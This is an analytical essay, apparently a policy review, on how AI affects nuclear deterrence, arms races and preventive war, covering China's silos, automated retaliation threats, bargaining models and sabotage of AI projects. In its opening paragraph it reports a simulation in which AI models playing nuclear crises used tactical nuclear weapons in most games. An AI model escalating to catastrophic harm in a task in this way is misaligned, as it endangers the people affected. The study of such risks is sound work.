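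Modern AI could replace Dead Hand's fixed rules with judgement, but there is little reason to trust that judgement. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes an experiment in which AI models played simulated nuclear crises. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Models may behave differently when they know the stakes are real, and a retaliation system would have a narrower task than running a whole crisis. Even so, the result is a reason not to give such a model any discretion over launch.

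### China's new silos

For decades China accepted that it might be unable to retaliate after an attack, and relied on potential attackers being unsure they could prevent retaliation. Wu thought this arrangement could be stable, because each side knew the weaknesses of its own force and tended to overestimate the other's. The arrangement depended on keeping the missiles' locations secret. If American AI became good at finding them, the United States would no longer doubt that it could prevent retaliation, while China would still be unsure it could retaliate.

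Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, attributes China's small arsenal mainly to a lack of money and technology, and doubts that it reflected any special wisdom about nuclear weapons. He quotes Mao Zedong's remark that there was little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures." Since becoming richer, China has adopted positions that it used to criticize the superpowers for holding.

The most visible change is China's construction of about 350 missile silos since 2020. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 320 of them are in three northern fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin, and are for solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly because they are already fueled. The Pentagon believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 of these silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images,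 though it may have happened when no satellite was taking pictures.

Even empty silos could be useful to China. An attacker that cannot tell which silos are full has to attack all 320, which would take 640 warheads at two per silo. That is more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. The silos are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so an attacker might have to use nuclear weapons.

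If 640 warheads were aimed at China's 320 silos, two at each, and each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, only about three missiles would survive even if every silo were full. Launching on warning, before the warheads arrived, would let China fire many more, and it seems to be preparing to do so. The Pentagon counted five Chinese early-warning satellites by early 2025 and reports exercises in what China calls "early warning counterstrike". In a drill in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy missile would hit it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his crews to launch from where they were. The Chinese report on the drill did not mention whether the battalion had nuclear weapons.

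Kristensen and colleagues caution that China might want these abilities to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, and not necessarily to launch on warning of an attack. They think nearly all Chinese warheads are stored separately from the missiles. To launch within minutes, crews would need to have the warheads already. President Xi Jinping has removed many commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, so he may be reluctant to give its crews warheads in peacetime.

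Some Chinese officials seem to have learned of the change late. Zhao recalls that in 2019 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, told a conference that launch on warning would be incompatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The armed forces evidently disagreed. Diplomats who do not know their own country's nuclear posture will find it hard to reassure other states about it.

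Dual-use nuclear technology partly determines how far the build-up can go. Kristensen and colleagues report that China's stocks of uranium and plutonium may be enough for about 1,000 warheads, but that adding another thousand by 2035 would require new material. China is building two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu that could, by some estimates, produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At 4 kilograms per warhead, that would be enough for about 80 warheads. China insists that the reactors are civilian, and some experts consider them a very inefficient way to make plutonium for weapons.

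### Why China is building

In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Hui Zhang (2026), a nuclear physicist at Harvard, attributes China's nuclear build-up mainly to American counterforce and missile defence. Zhang argues that China has always designed its nuclear force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could retaliate against Soviet cities. In 2019 it still had only about 290 warheads, mostly for missiles that could not reach the American mainland. By then, however, its leaders had regarded the United States as their main adversary for several years, and during military reforms in 2015–16 they had decided on the scale of a new force.

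Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the Minimum*, also partly blames China's nuclear expansion on American missile defence, American nuclear doctrine and the collapse in relations between the two countries. *What the West Misses About China's Nuclear Build-up* points out that American intelligence agencies reached a similar view in their 2024 threat assessment, which tied the expansion to Chinese leaders' fear of an American first strike.

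Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, accepts that American weapons worried China but gives four reasons to doubt that they were the main cause:

- American forces improved gradually, and China had not reacted on this scale to President Reagan's missile defence plan in 1983 or to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.
- Silos are an expensive answer to missile defence compared with decoys or manoeuvring missiles.
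- Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the build-up and still do not understand its military purpose.
- China's state media dismissed the silos as windmills, although the government could have blamed the United States for them.

China's failure to react in the 1980s is little evidence of what a rich rival would do, because China was then poor and almost an American ally. The point about silos is a good objection to missile defence as the cause, but Zhao accepts that silos may help against a disarming strike, which is the other half of Zhang's explanation. The experts may have been surprised only because nobody consulted them, as Zhao describes a policy process that has become more secretive and has pushed them aside. The denials are puzzling under any explanation, though a country that relies on concealment has reasons not to discuss its missiles.

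Zhao's explanation centres on Xi, who expected American hostility to grow as China caught up and believed that a larger arsenal would make Washington accept China's rise. Soon after taking power, in December 2012, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word earlier leaders had rarely used for it. He upgraded the force to a full military service in 2015 and called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of great-power status in 2016. Zhao's best evidence is Xi's March 2021 order to "accelerate" the work, because it followed a sharp deterioration in political relations with Washington rather than a new American weapon.

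Domestic politics may also have contributed to China's strengthening of its nuclear forces. *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements* (Leveringhaus, 2025) describes how the Communist Party has raised the national and political value of nuclear weapons under Xi, partly by celebrating the history of the programme. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, 2023) emphasizes Chinese experts' growing worry that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons in a war it was losing. This worry grew as China's conventional forces became stronger and the United States developed lower-yield nuclear weapons.

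These explanations can all be partly true, since a leader who expects hostility will also see a rival's missile defences as more threatening. Zhang and Zhao both place the main decisions around 2015 and 2016. That was before large language models, so a lead in AI is unlikely to have been a major cause. The case is better evidence of how a state reacts to the prospect of counterforce in general.

The explanations differ in what they imply for American policy. If Zhang is right, China's future arsenal will depend heavily on which defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds, whereas if Zhao is right, American restraint in building them would achieve less unless political relations also improved. China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, the year President Trump announced Golden Dome, but this is a poor test of either explanation because both countries' programmes take years.

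### Russia and Pakistan

Russia worries about missile defence too, but it already had a huge arsenal and, until this year, a treaty limit on it. It has concentrated on new ways to deliver warheads. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones, hypersonic gliders and a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon.

These weapons affect stability differently. An underwater drone takes many hours to cross an ocean, so it is useless for a surprise attack on missile silos and mainly strengthens retaliation. A hypersonic glider can change course, which makes its target hard to predict and may leave the defender less time to decide. The anti-satellite weapon is probably the most dangerous in a crisis. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites that warn of nuclear attack, along with civilian ones, and the victim might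 take their loss as the start of a first strike.

Russia also uses nuclear threats to compensate for conventional weakness against NATO. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a report that American intelligence once put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. They think the threats may have helped keep NATO from intervening more directly. But Russia did not carry them out, and repeated threats may become less believable. CEPA, a Washington research institute, finds no substantial evidence that China is likely to copy this posture.

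Pakistan faces a much larger Indian army and refuses to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Since 2011 it has tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 70 kilometres, which it could use against Indian troops advancing into its territory. To be useful, the launchers would have to be near the front, where Indian forces could capture or destroy them. Pakistan's leaders might then feel pressure to use them early or to let local commanders decide when to fire. Better Indian surveillance would increase that pressure by making the launchers easier to find.

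Pakistan's nuclear threats have not prevented every attack on it. In 1999 it moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the change, but India fought back and the troops withdrew. India also struck Pakistani bases in May 2025 without provoking a nuclear response. Pakistan's real threshold for using nuclear weapons therefore seems higher than its posture implies. This is reassuring as long as India does not rely on it.

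### Are automated threats more believable?

A system that a vulnerable state builds to guarantee retaliation could also support a threat to use nuclear weapons first. Such threats are usually hard to believe, because carrying them out against a nuclear-armed state would be close to suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that only he can still swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to find out whether handing the launch decision to a computer has the same effect.

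In one hypothetical scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, President Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

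Each person in the two public studies saw one version, chosen at random. The second study made the contrast less stark by dropping a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision. Few Members of Parliament (MPs) took part in the third study, so each saw both versions, in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
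| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for NATO strikes despite the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

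In the first study, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed NATO strikes when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not, but between 42 and 47 per cent supported the strikes in both cases. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, so the threat did less long-term harm to Russia than Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted.

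It is unclear why the MPs were less willing to support strikes against an automated threat, since they thought Russia no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or that they thought an automated system would be easier to cite as a reason for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. The nine-point effect has a p-value of about 0.02, which implies a 95 per cent interval of very roughly 1 to 17 points, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

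The wording also gave the automated threat an advantage it would lack in reality, because respondents learned that the system was definitely on. A real government would have to prove that its secret software was on, and it could keep a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the threat, but argue that the threat might still work if the target thought the system might be active.

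Surveys of the public may offer some evidence about leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites mostly responded to changes in a scenario as the public did. Public opinion can also influence officials directly. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment with British parliamentarians and British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a state without nuclear weapons.

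But elites and the public differ considerably in their initial support for nuclear use, so surveys are better for comparing the effects of different threats than for estimating how likely a government is to give in. An MP answering a questionnaire has no secret intelligence, no military advisers and no responsibility for the outcome. In Britain the prime minister would make the decision, and none of the three studies can show what a prime minister would do.

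They also tested only the target's side, not whether a leader would ever give a computer control of nuclear weapons. Many leaders would probably refuse because they want to be able to change their minds. The most tempted may be those who fear that a first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation.

### How the stronger side reads these responses

Measures one state takes for its own safety can make its rival feel less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. For example, Chinese planners may see China's silos as a way to survive an American attack, while American planners see room for 320 more missiles that could reach their cities. Secrecy makes this worse. China does not disclose how many of its dual-capable DF-26 missiles have nuclear missions, so American experts often assume that most do, according to Zhao's *China and America Are Courting Nuclear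 Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026).

President Trump has predicted faster growth in China's nuclear arsenal than the Pentagon has. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes him as predicting in October 2025 that China would equal the United States in nuclear weapons in five years. *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi in November 2026, he expected China to catch up "within 10 years". To match today's American stockpile in ten years, China would have to add about 308 warheads a year. The Pentagon's highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, would be less than half the American total, and the Pentagon has left that projection out of its recent reports.

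Earlier American forecasts were also too high. Kristensen and colleagues note that in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate that year was in the low 200s. Forecasters have a reason to overestimate a rival, because underestimating one could be disastrous, while overestimating mostly costs money. But if the United States builds weapons in response to an overestimate, China then has to respond to those weapons.

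This has already affected arms control. Foreign Affairs reports that Washington let New START lapse because it did not want limits that left China out. China thinks its build-up is working, because it believes the Trump administration has become more careful about Taiwan. Each government therefore has evidence in favor of building more weapons. Reif (2026) argues in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* that the United States should pursue arms control now, because a build-up would give it no bargaining leverage in the near term.

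AI could add to this cycle even when the weaker state chooses the calmer responses. If China relies more on mobile missiles and decoys, the United States would probably buy more sensors and train better software to find the missiles among the decoys. Chinese planners cannot observe how well that software works. If they assume the worst, they may decide that hiding no longer protects their missiles and that they must be ready to launch them within minutes.

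## Whether a lead, or the prospect of one, makes war more likely

Two rivals can live in peace despite a large military gap. War is harder to avoid when one of them expects the gap to change soon, because the state that will become stronger may not keep a bargain it makes now. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why, and much of the later writing about AI and war builds on its argument.

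### A gap that both sides know

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them. The stronger state would win a war with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side 0.1. The stronger state therefore expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting, and the weaker one expects 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Both do better with any settlement that gives the stronger state between 0.8 and 1. If the two were evenly matched, the range would be 0.4 to 0.6. Both ranges are 0.2 wide, which is the sum of the two sides' war costs. The gap in strength affects how much each side gets, but doesn't give either a reason to fight.

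This assumes that the two governments roughly agree on the size of the gap. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Together, the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning came to far more than 100 percent, which left little room for a settlement. Fearon points out that Japan could not easily correct the Russian estimate. Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed explanation would have given away Japan's war plan. A state whose software could find a rival's mobile missiles would have the same problem, since proving it would show the rival what to change.

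Even a well-understood gap is dangerous if striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose a state's chance of winning is p_f when it attacks first and p_s when its rival does. If p_f − p_s exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, any settlement leaves at least one side better off attacking. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 strongly believed that attacking first was an advantage, but they had the same weapons a month earlier and were at peace. He thinks that first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

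### A gap that is about to change

A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. A two-period example shows how this can lead to war. A rising state, R, and a declining state, D, divide a stake worth 1 in each period. R would win a war now with probability p, and a war in the next period with probability p + Δ. A war now would settle the division for both periods and would reduce D's payoff by c_D and R's by c_R.

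- If D attacks now, it expects 2(1 − p) − c_D.
- If D waits, the most that R can give it in the first period is the whole stake, 1.
- In the second period R will accept no less than it could get by fighting, which is p + Δ − c_R. D can keep at most the rest, 1 − p − Δ + c_R.

D therefore attacks if 2(1 − p) − c_D is greater than 2 − p − Δ + c_R, which simplifies to

Δ > p + c_D + c_R.

Suppose a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, divide a stake worth 1 today and another worth 1 later, and the winner of a war today takes both. R's chance of winning a war is p today and will rise by Δ, so D loses Δ by waiting. R can compensate D by giving up its share of today's stake, worth p, and both sides avoid the costs of war. D therefore does better by attacking only if Δ is greater than p plus both sides' costs. If p is 0.3 and each side's cost is 0.1, that threshold is 0.5. If R's chance of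 winning will rise to 0.9, Δ is 0.6, and D expects 1.3 from attacking and at most 1.2 from waiting.

Both sides would prefer a settlement that gave D 0.7 in each period. D would get 1.4 in total and R would get 0.6, compared with the 1.3 and 0.5 they expect from a war now. But D knows that R would not keep to the settlement, because in the second period R could expect 0.8 from fighting and only 0.3 from the settlement. D can have a reason to fight now even if it doesn't believe that R will ever attack, because, as Fearon puts it, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later.

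The example's assumptions favor peace, because D keeps all the gains from avoiding a war in the second period. If R could make a final demand at that point, as in Fearon's model, D would attack whenever Δ exceeded p (0.3). The example also has only one period after the shift. If the new balance lasted for five periods, D would lose five times as much by waiting, and the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

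Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning whatever is left to divide after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of the stake and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition becomes

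Δ(1 − d) > d.

With d = 0.2, a shift of more than 0.25 in one period leads to war. A total shift of 0.5 spread evenly over ten periods does not lead to war, because each step is 0.05 and the states can adjust their bargain as they go. This suggests that a sudden jump in AI capability is more dangerous than gradual progress to the same level.

R can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own growth. Fearon mentions the old European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models an AI leader that wants to convince its rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to override the rival's sovereignty. A promise would not work, since a leader with bad intentions would make the same promise. The signal has to be one that such a leader would lose too much by sending.

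### When retaliation is secure

Nuclear weapons raise the expected cost of attacking. With D's main cities again worth a thousand times the stake, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation raises the threshold from 0.5 to 10.5. But Δ cannot exceed 0.7 in this example, because R's chance of winning cannot be more than one. Even with a shift that large, D would attack only if the chance of retaliation were below one in 5,000.

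A shift in power is therefore most dangerous when it also changes who can retaliate. If R has no secure deterrent yet but will soon have one, D has a last chance to attack with little risk of nuclear retaliation. If R already has nuclear weapons and will soon be able to disarm D, attacking is extremely dangerous, but so is waiting, because D would lose its protection against all of R's future demands. That protection is worth much more than a share of what is at stake in one dispute. If D valued the protection at 20 times the stake, it could rationally accept up to a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war to keep it. A full-scale attack on a nuclear-armed state would be far riskier than that, so D would look for a smaller action, such as sabotaging the programme that threatened it.

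### Hidden programmes and unknown technologies

The argument so far has assumed that both states know exactly what is coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power result from a state's decision to invest in weapons, and that its rival may not see the investment. When the investment is perfectly visible, their model predicts peace, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it. When a state can hide the investment, it may try to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. In 2003, for example, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

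Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study a different uncertainty, in which both sides know about the programme but not when it will succeed. War is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and durable. In the two-period example, if the shift happens with probability λ, D attacks when λΔ exceeds p + c_D + c_R. A shift of 0.6 then leads to war only if D thinks the shift is at least 83 per cent likely.

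Bas and Coe give the Musket Wars in New Zealand as one example. In the early nineteenth century, Māori tribes on the northern coast got muskets from European traders and attacked tribes that had none. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe consider these wars preventive, because the armed tribes expected their advantage to be temporary. The evidence also fits simple opportunism, since a tribe with muskets could gain by attacking one without them even if its advantage was going to last.

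In Bas and Coe's model, states are less likely to fight over a new technology when they cannot foresee what it will do, because most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly and governments will expect the same of the next one. War becomes more likely once they can confidently predict a large effect. Both sides may then have reason to fight even before either has the weapon. Bas and Coe think this contributed to the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours.

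*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Leaders who dismiss it as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, and would find it hard to justify attacking a nuclear-armed rival for what looks like harmless computing. But they might take the risk if they saw a rival's leading systems rapidly improving themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, however, argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence. The two papers disagree largely about what leaders will believe, and leaders' disbelief will do less to prevent war as AI becomes more impressive.

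A government that does take a programme seriously still has reasons to wait. In Bas and Coe (2016), *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, a state watches a rival's nuclear programme and attacks only when success seems imminent. It may misjudge how close the rival is, and either be surprised by a finished bomb or attack a programme that was not close to success. Better monitoring of a state's programme, or measures that slow it down, can even encourage that state to seek the bomb. One plausible reason is that a government that feels well informed about a rival's programme will put off attacking, which gives the programme more time.

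Timing also complicates negotiation. In separate work, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep building.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

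Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's rivals would rather disable its superintelligence project than wait, because the state might be able to disarm them if it controlled the superintelligence and would endanger everybody if it lost control. Any state considering such a project should expect this and would therefore hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

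They describe a ladder of actions that a rival could take:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Threats against things unrelated to AI, or wider hostilities.

To keep the arrangement stable, governments would make this ladder known in advance, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary commercial service. Burying a large data centre would be a poor defence, because it could take three to five times as long to build and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it.

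In the two-period example, sabotage gives D a way to prevent the shift without going to war. Hendrycks and colleagues favor secret sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may mistake an attack for a bug. But a victim that makes this mistake learns nothing about its rival's determination, so secret attacks are better at delaying a project than at deterring one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise other objections in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every intellectual field.) Progress also comes from better algorithms and chips, which attacks on data centres do not stop. Developers may eventually be able to train leading models on computers spread over many sites. They may also become so good at stopping hackers and spies that only missiles would work.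 A government might then fire missiles at a data centre after misjudging what was happening inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that sabotage could slow AI progress for a while but not stop it permanently.

The objection about algorithms seems the most serious. Debs and Monteiro's peaceful result depends on a rival being able to see the investment. A rival can see a building the size of Colossus 2 from space, but not a discovery that lets a smaller building do the same work. The research on nuclear programmes is another reason for caution, because Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage among the measures that may be counterproductive.

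Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think that carefully designed deterrence deserves study, because racing also raises the risk of nuclear war. Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state's payoff is 4 for racing and 3 for holding back. If the rival races, the payoffs are 2 and 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 4 to 3 because a narrow lead may not bring dominance and a rival may steal the leading model. They lower the 2 to 1 because a race adds dangers such as preventive war and loss of control.

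With the new numbers, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better by racing against one that races, so its best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This result requires the full change from 4 to 3, because at 3.1 racing would again be better whatever the rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyses a similar game between two states and calculates how large the losses from racing would have to be before pausing served their interests.

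### The argument for superiority

A lasting lead may also prevent wars. If the weaker side expects to lose more from any escalation, it has more reason to avoid a confrontation or to back down. Matthew Kroenig makes this argument about nuclear arsenals in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He treats a crisis as a contest in risk-taking, in which the state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater risks. His data cover 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises. The state with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for the state with fewer.

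Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion the same year in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*. They examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that were meant to make another state change its behaviour, and found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than others. They argue that coercive threats work best when the state making them could seize what it wants by force, or could punish the target with few consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both.

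Both findings can be right, because Kroenig compares larger nuclear arsenals with smaller ones and counts successful defence as a win, while Sechser and Fuhrmann study only demands for change. Kroenig's sample is small, and many of his cases involve the same few rivals. The sample also leaves out confrontations that never became crises, so it can't show whether superiority makes crises more or less common.

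Neither result applies directly to AI. A lead in AI could give a state accurate conventional strikes and cyberattacks, which it could use with much less harm to itself than nuclear weapons. An AI lead might therefore be more useful for coercion than a lead in warheads, provided the target did not respond with nuclear weapons.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The clearest historical test of the preventive motive is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote himself a note to get plenty of atomic bombs and then "drop one on Stalin". Officials seriously discussed a preventive attack, but the United States let its monopoly end without attacking.

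Some historians think the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb because it was poorly prepared for such a war. It had sent most of its soldiers home, had few bombs, and did not know where all the important Soviet nuclear sites were. Bas and Coe reply that it could have rearmed in 1946 as quickly as it did after 1950. Other historians emphasize moral objections to killing millions of civilians without provocation. Bas and Coe add that Washington thought it had more time. American intelligence expected the first Soviet test by about 1953, with only a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952, so Washington had good reason to postpone both the decision and the expense. The Soviet test in August 1949 surprised it.

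The mistaken forecast explains the delay well, but it does not explain why the United States held back in 1950. It had about 300 warheads by then, while the Soviet Union had about five and no reliable way to deliver them to American cities. If timing had been the only obstacle, the United States could still have attacked. Its restraint suggests that material and moral concerns mattered too.

The American nuclear monopoly is also weak evidence for the benefits of superiority. It did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. The United States moved bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Soviets did not shoot down the planes supplying the city, and they lifted the blockade after 11 months. The monopoly may still have kept the crisis from becoming a war.

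### China's first bomb

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe this in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2001). In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had an envoy ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would cooperate against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 judged that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

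This decision fits the condition Δ > p + c_D + c_R. American officials were nearly certain that China would succeed, but they expected the shift to be small because China would be unable to hit the American mainland for many years. An attack could have started a war in Asia and would probably only have delayed the bomb. The size of the shift also depends heavily on how far ahead a government looks. The long-term shift turned out to be much larger than the one in the 1964 study.

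### Cuba, 1962

In 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had a little over 3,000, few of which could reach American territory. Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, partly to protect its government and partly to narrow this gap quickly. This was the kind of hidden investment Debs and Monteiro describe. An American spy plane photographed the sites in October, before all the missiles were ready. Kennedy considered an air strike but chose a naval blockade, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles.

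The outcome of the Cuban missile crisis fits Kroenig's argument, because the United States had more warheads and got most of what it wanted. But it also had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba, which Sechser and Fuhrmann would expect to make its threats more effective. Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. One crisis cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

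The Cuban missile crisis is harder to reconcile with the idea that secure retaliation makes a shift in power harmless. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. By the calculation above, a far smaller chance should have outweighed anything the missiles might have changed. Kennedy chose a step that might lead to war and hoped Khrushchev would stop first, which the two-period example leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* uses the crisis as a precedent for states taking such risks over AI.

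The American nuclear lead may have helped Kennedy win the Cuban missile crisis, but it was also one of the reasons Khrushchev sent the missiles. A state far behind in AI might likewise try to offset its rival's lead quickly, for example by secretly moving weapons closer to the rival or sabotaging its data centres.

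## How states read the same technology differently

Soviet leaders saw their missiles in Cuba as a way to protect an ally and narrow the gap with American nuclear forces, while American leaders saw a threat to their own cities. Governments can disagree about AI in the same way because they fear different kinds of attack and keep secret what their own AI can do. They also use the same satellites and networks for several purposes, so a government may misjudge the purpose of an attack on its systems.

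### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning system can miss a real attack, or it can report one that isn't happening. Which failure a government fears more depends largely on its arsenal. Suppose its leaders must decide whether to fire before a reported attack lands. Let P be the probability that the report is true, M the extra harm from waiting if it is true, and F the harm from firing if it is false. Firing early is better only if P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, which means

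P > F / (F + M).

The United States has missiles on submarines that would survive an attack, so it would lose relatively little by waiting. If launching on a false alarm would be 99 times as harmful as waiting during a real attack, it should launch only if it is more than 99 per cent sure the attack is real. A state that expects to lose nearly all its weapons may consider waiting much more harmful. If launching on a false alarm would be only three times as harmful as waiting, the threshold drops to 75 per cent. Two governments with identical software and the same warning, judged 90 per cent likely to be real, could therefore make opposite decisions.

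*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical works on AI. Unlike American military analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about missing an attack.

The two countries also seem to guard against false alarms differently. The United States wants two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radars, to confirm an attack separately. Chinese researchers have worked on software that combines data from many sensors into a single assessment. This is faster and still works if one sensor fails, but it can hide that the assessment depends on one faulty source. If satellites and radars each gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, independently, both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. If bad satellite data alone could trigger an alarm in a combined system,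 that system would still give a false alarm on one day in a thousand.

Richter and Tom conclude that China probably has no firm two-sensor rule, though they admit this is hard to know. Their evidence comes largely from engineers' articles, and engineers tend to propose technical solutions whatever the launch rules are. They also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. In 2021, a writer in the Chinese army's newspaper warned against doing so, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

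Each side also doubts that its own nuclear forces can stay hidden. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that suggested putting US missiles on trucks in case AI and better sensors exposed US submarines. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared US technology for tracking missiles on trucks.

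### What governments reveal

Of the three countries that Saalman compares, the United States publishes by far the most about AI and its nuclear forces, followed by China. Indian officials barely discuss the subject. A 2022 Indian defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to talk to Saalman about the link between AI and nuclear forces.

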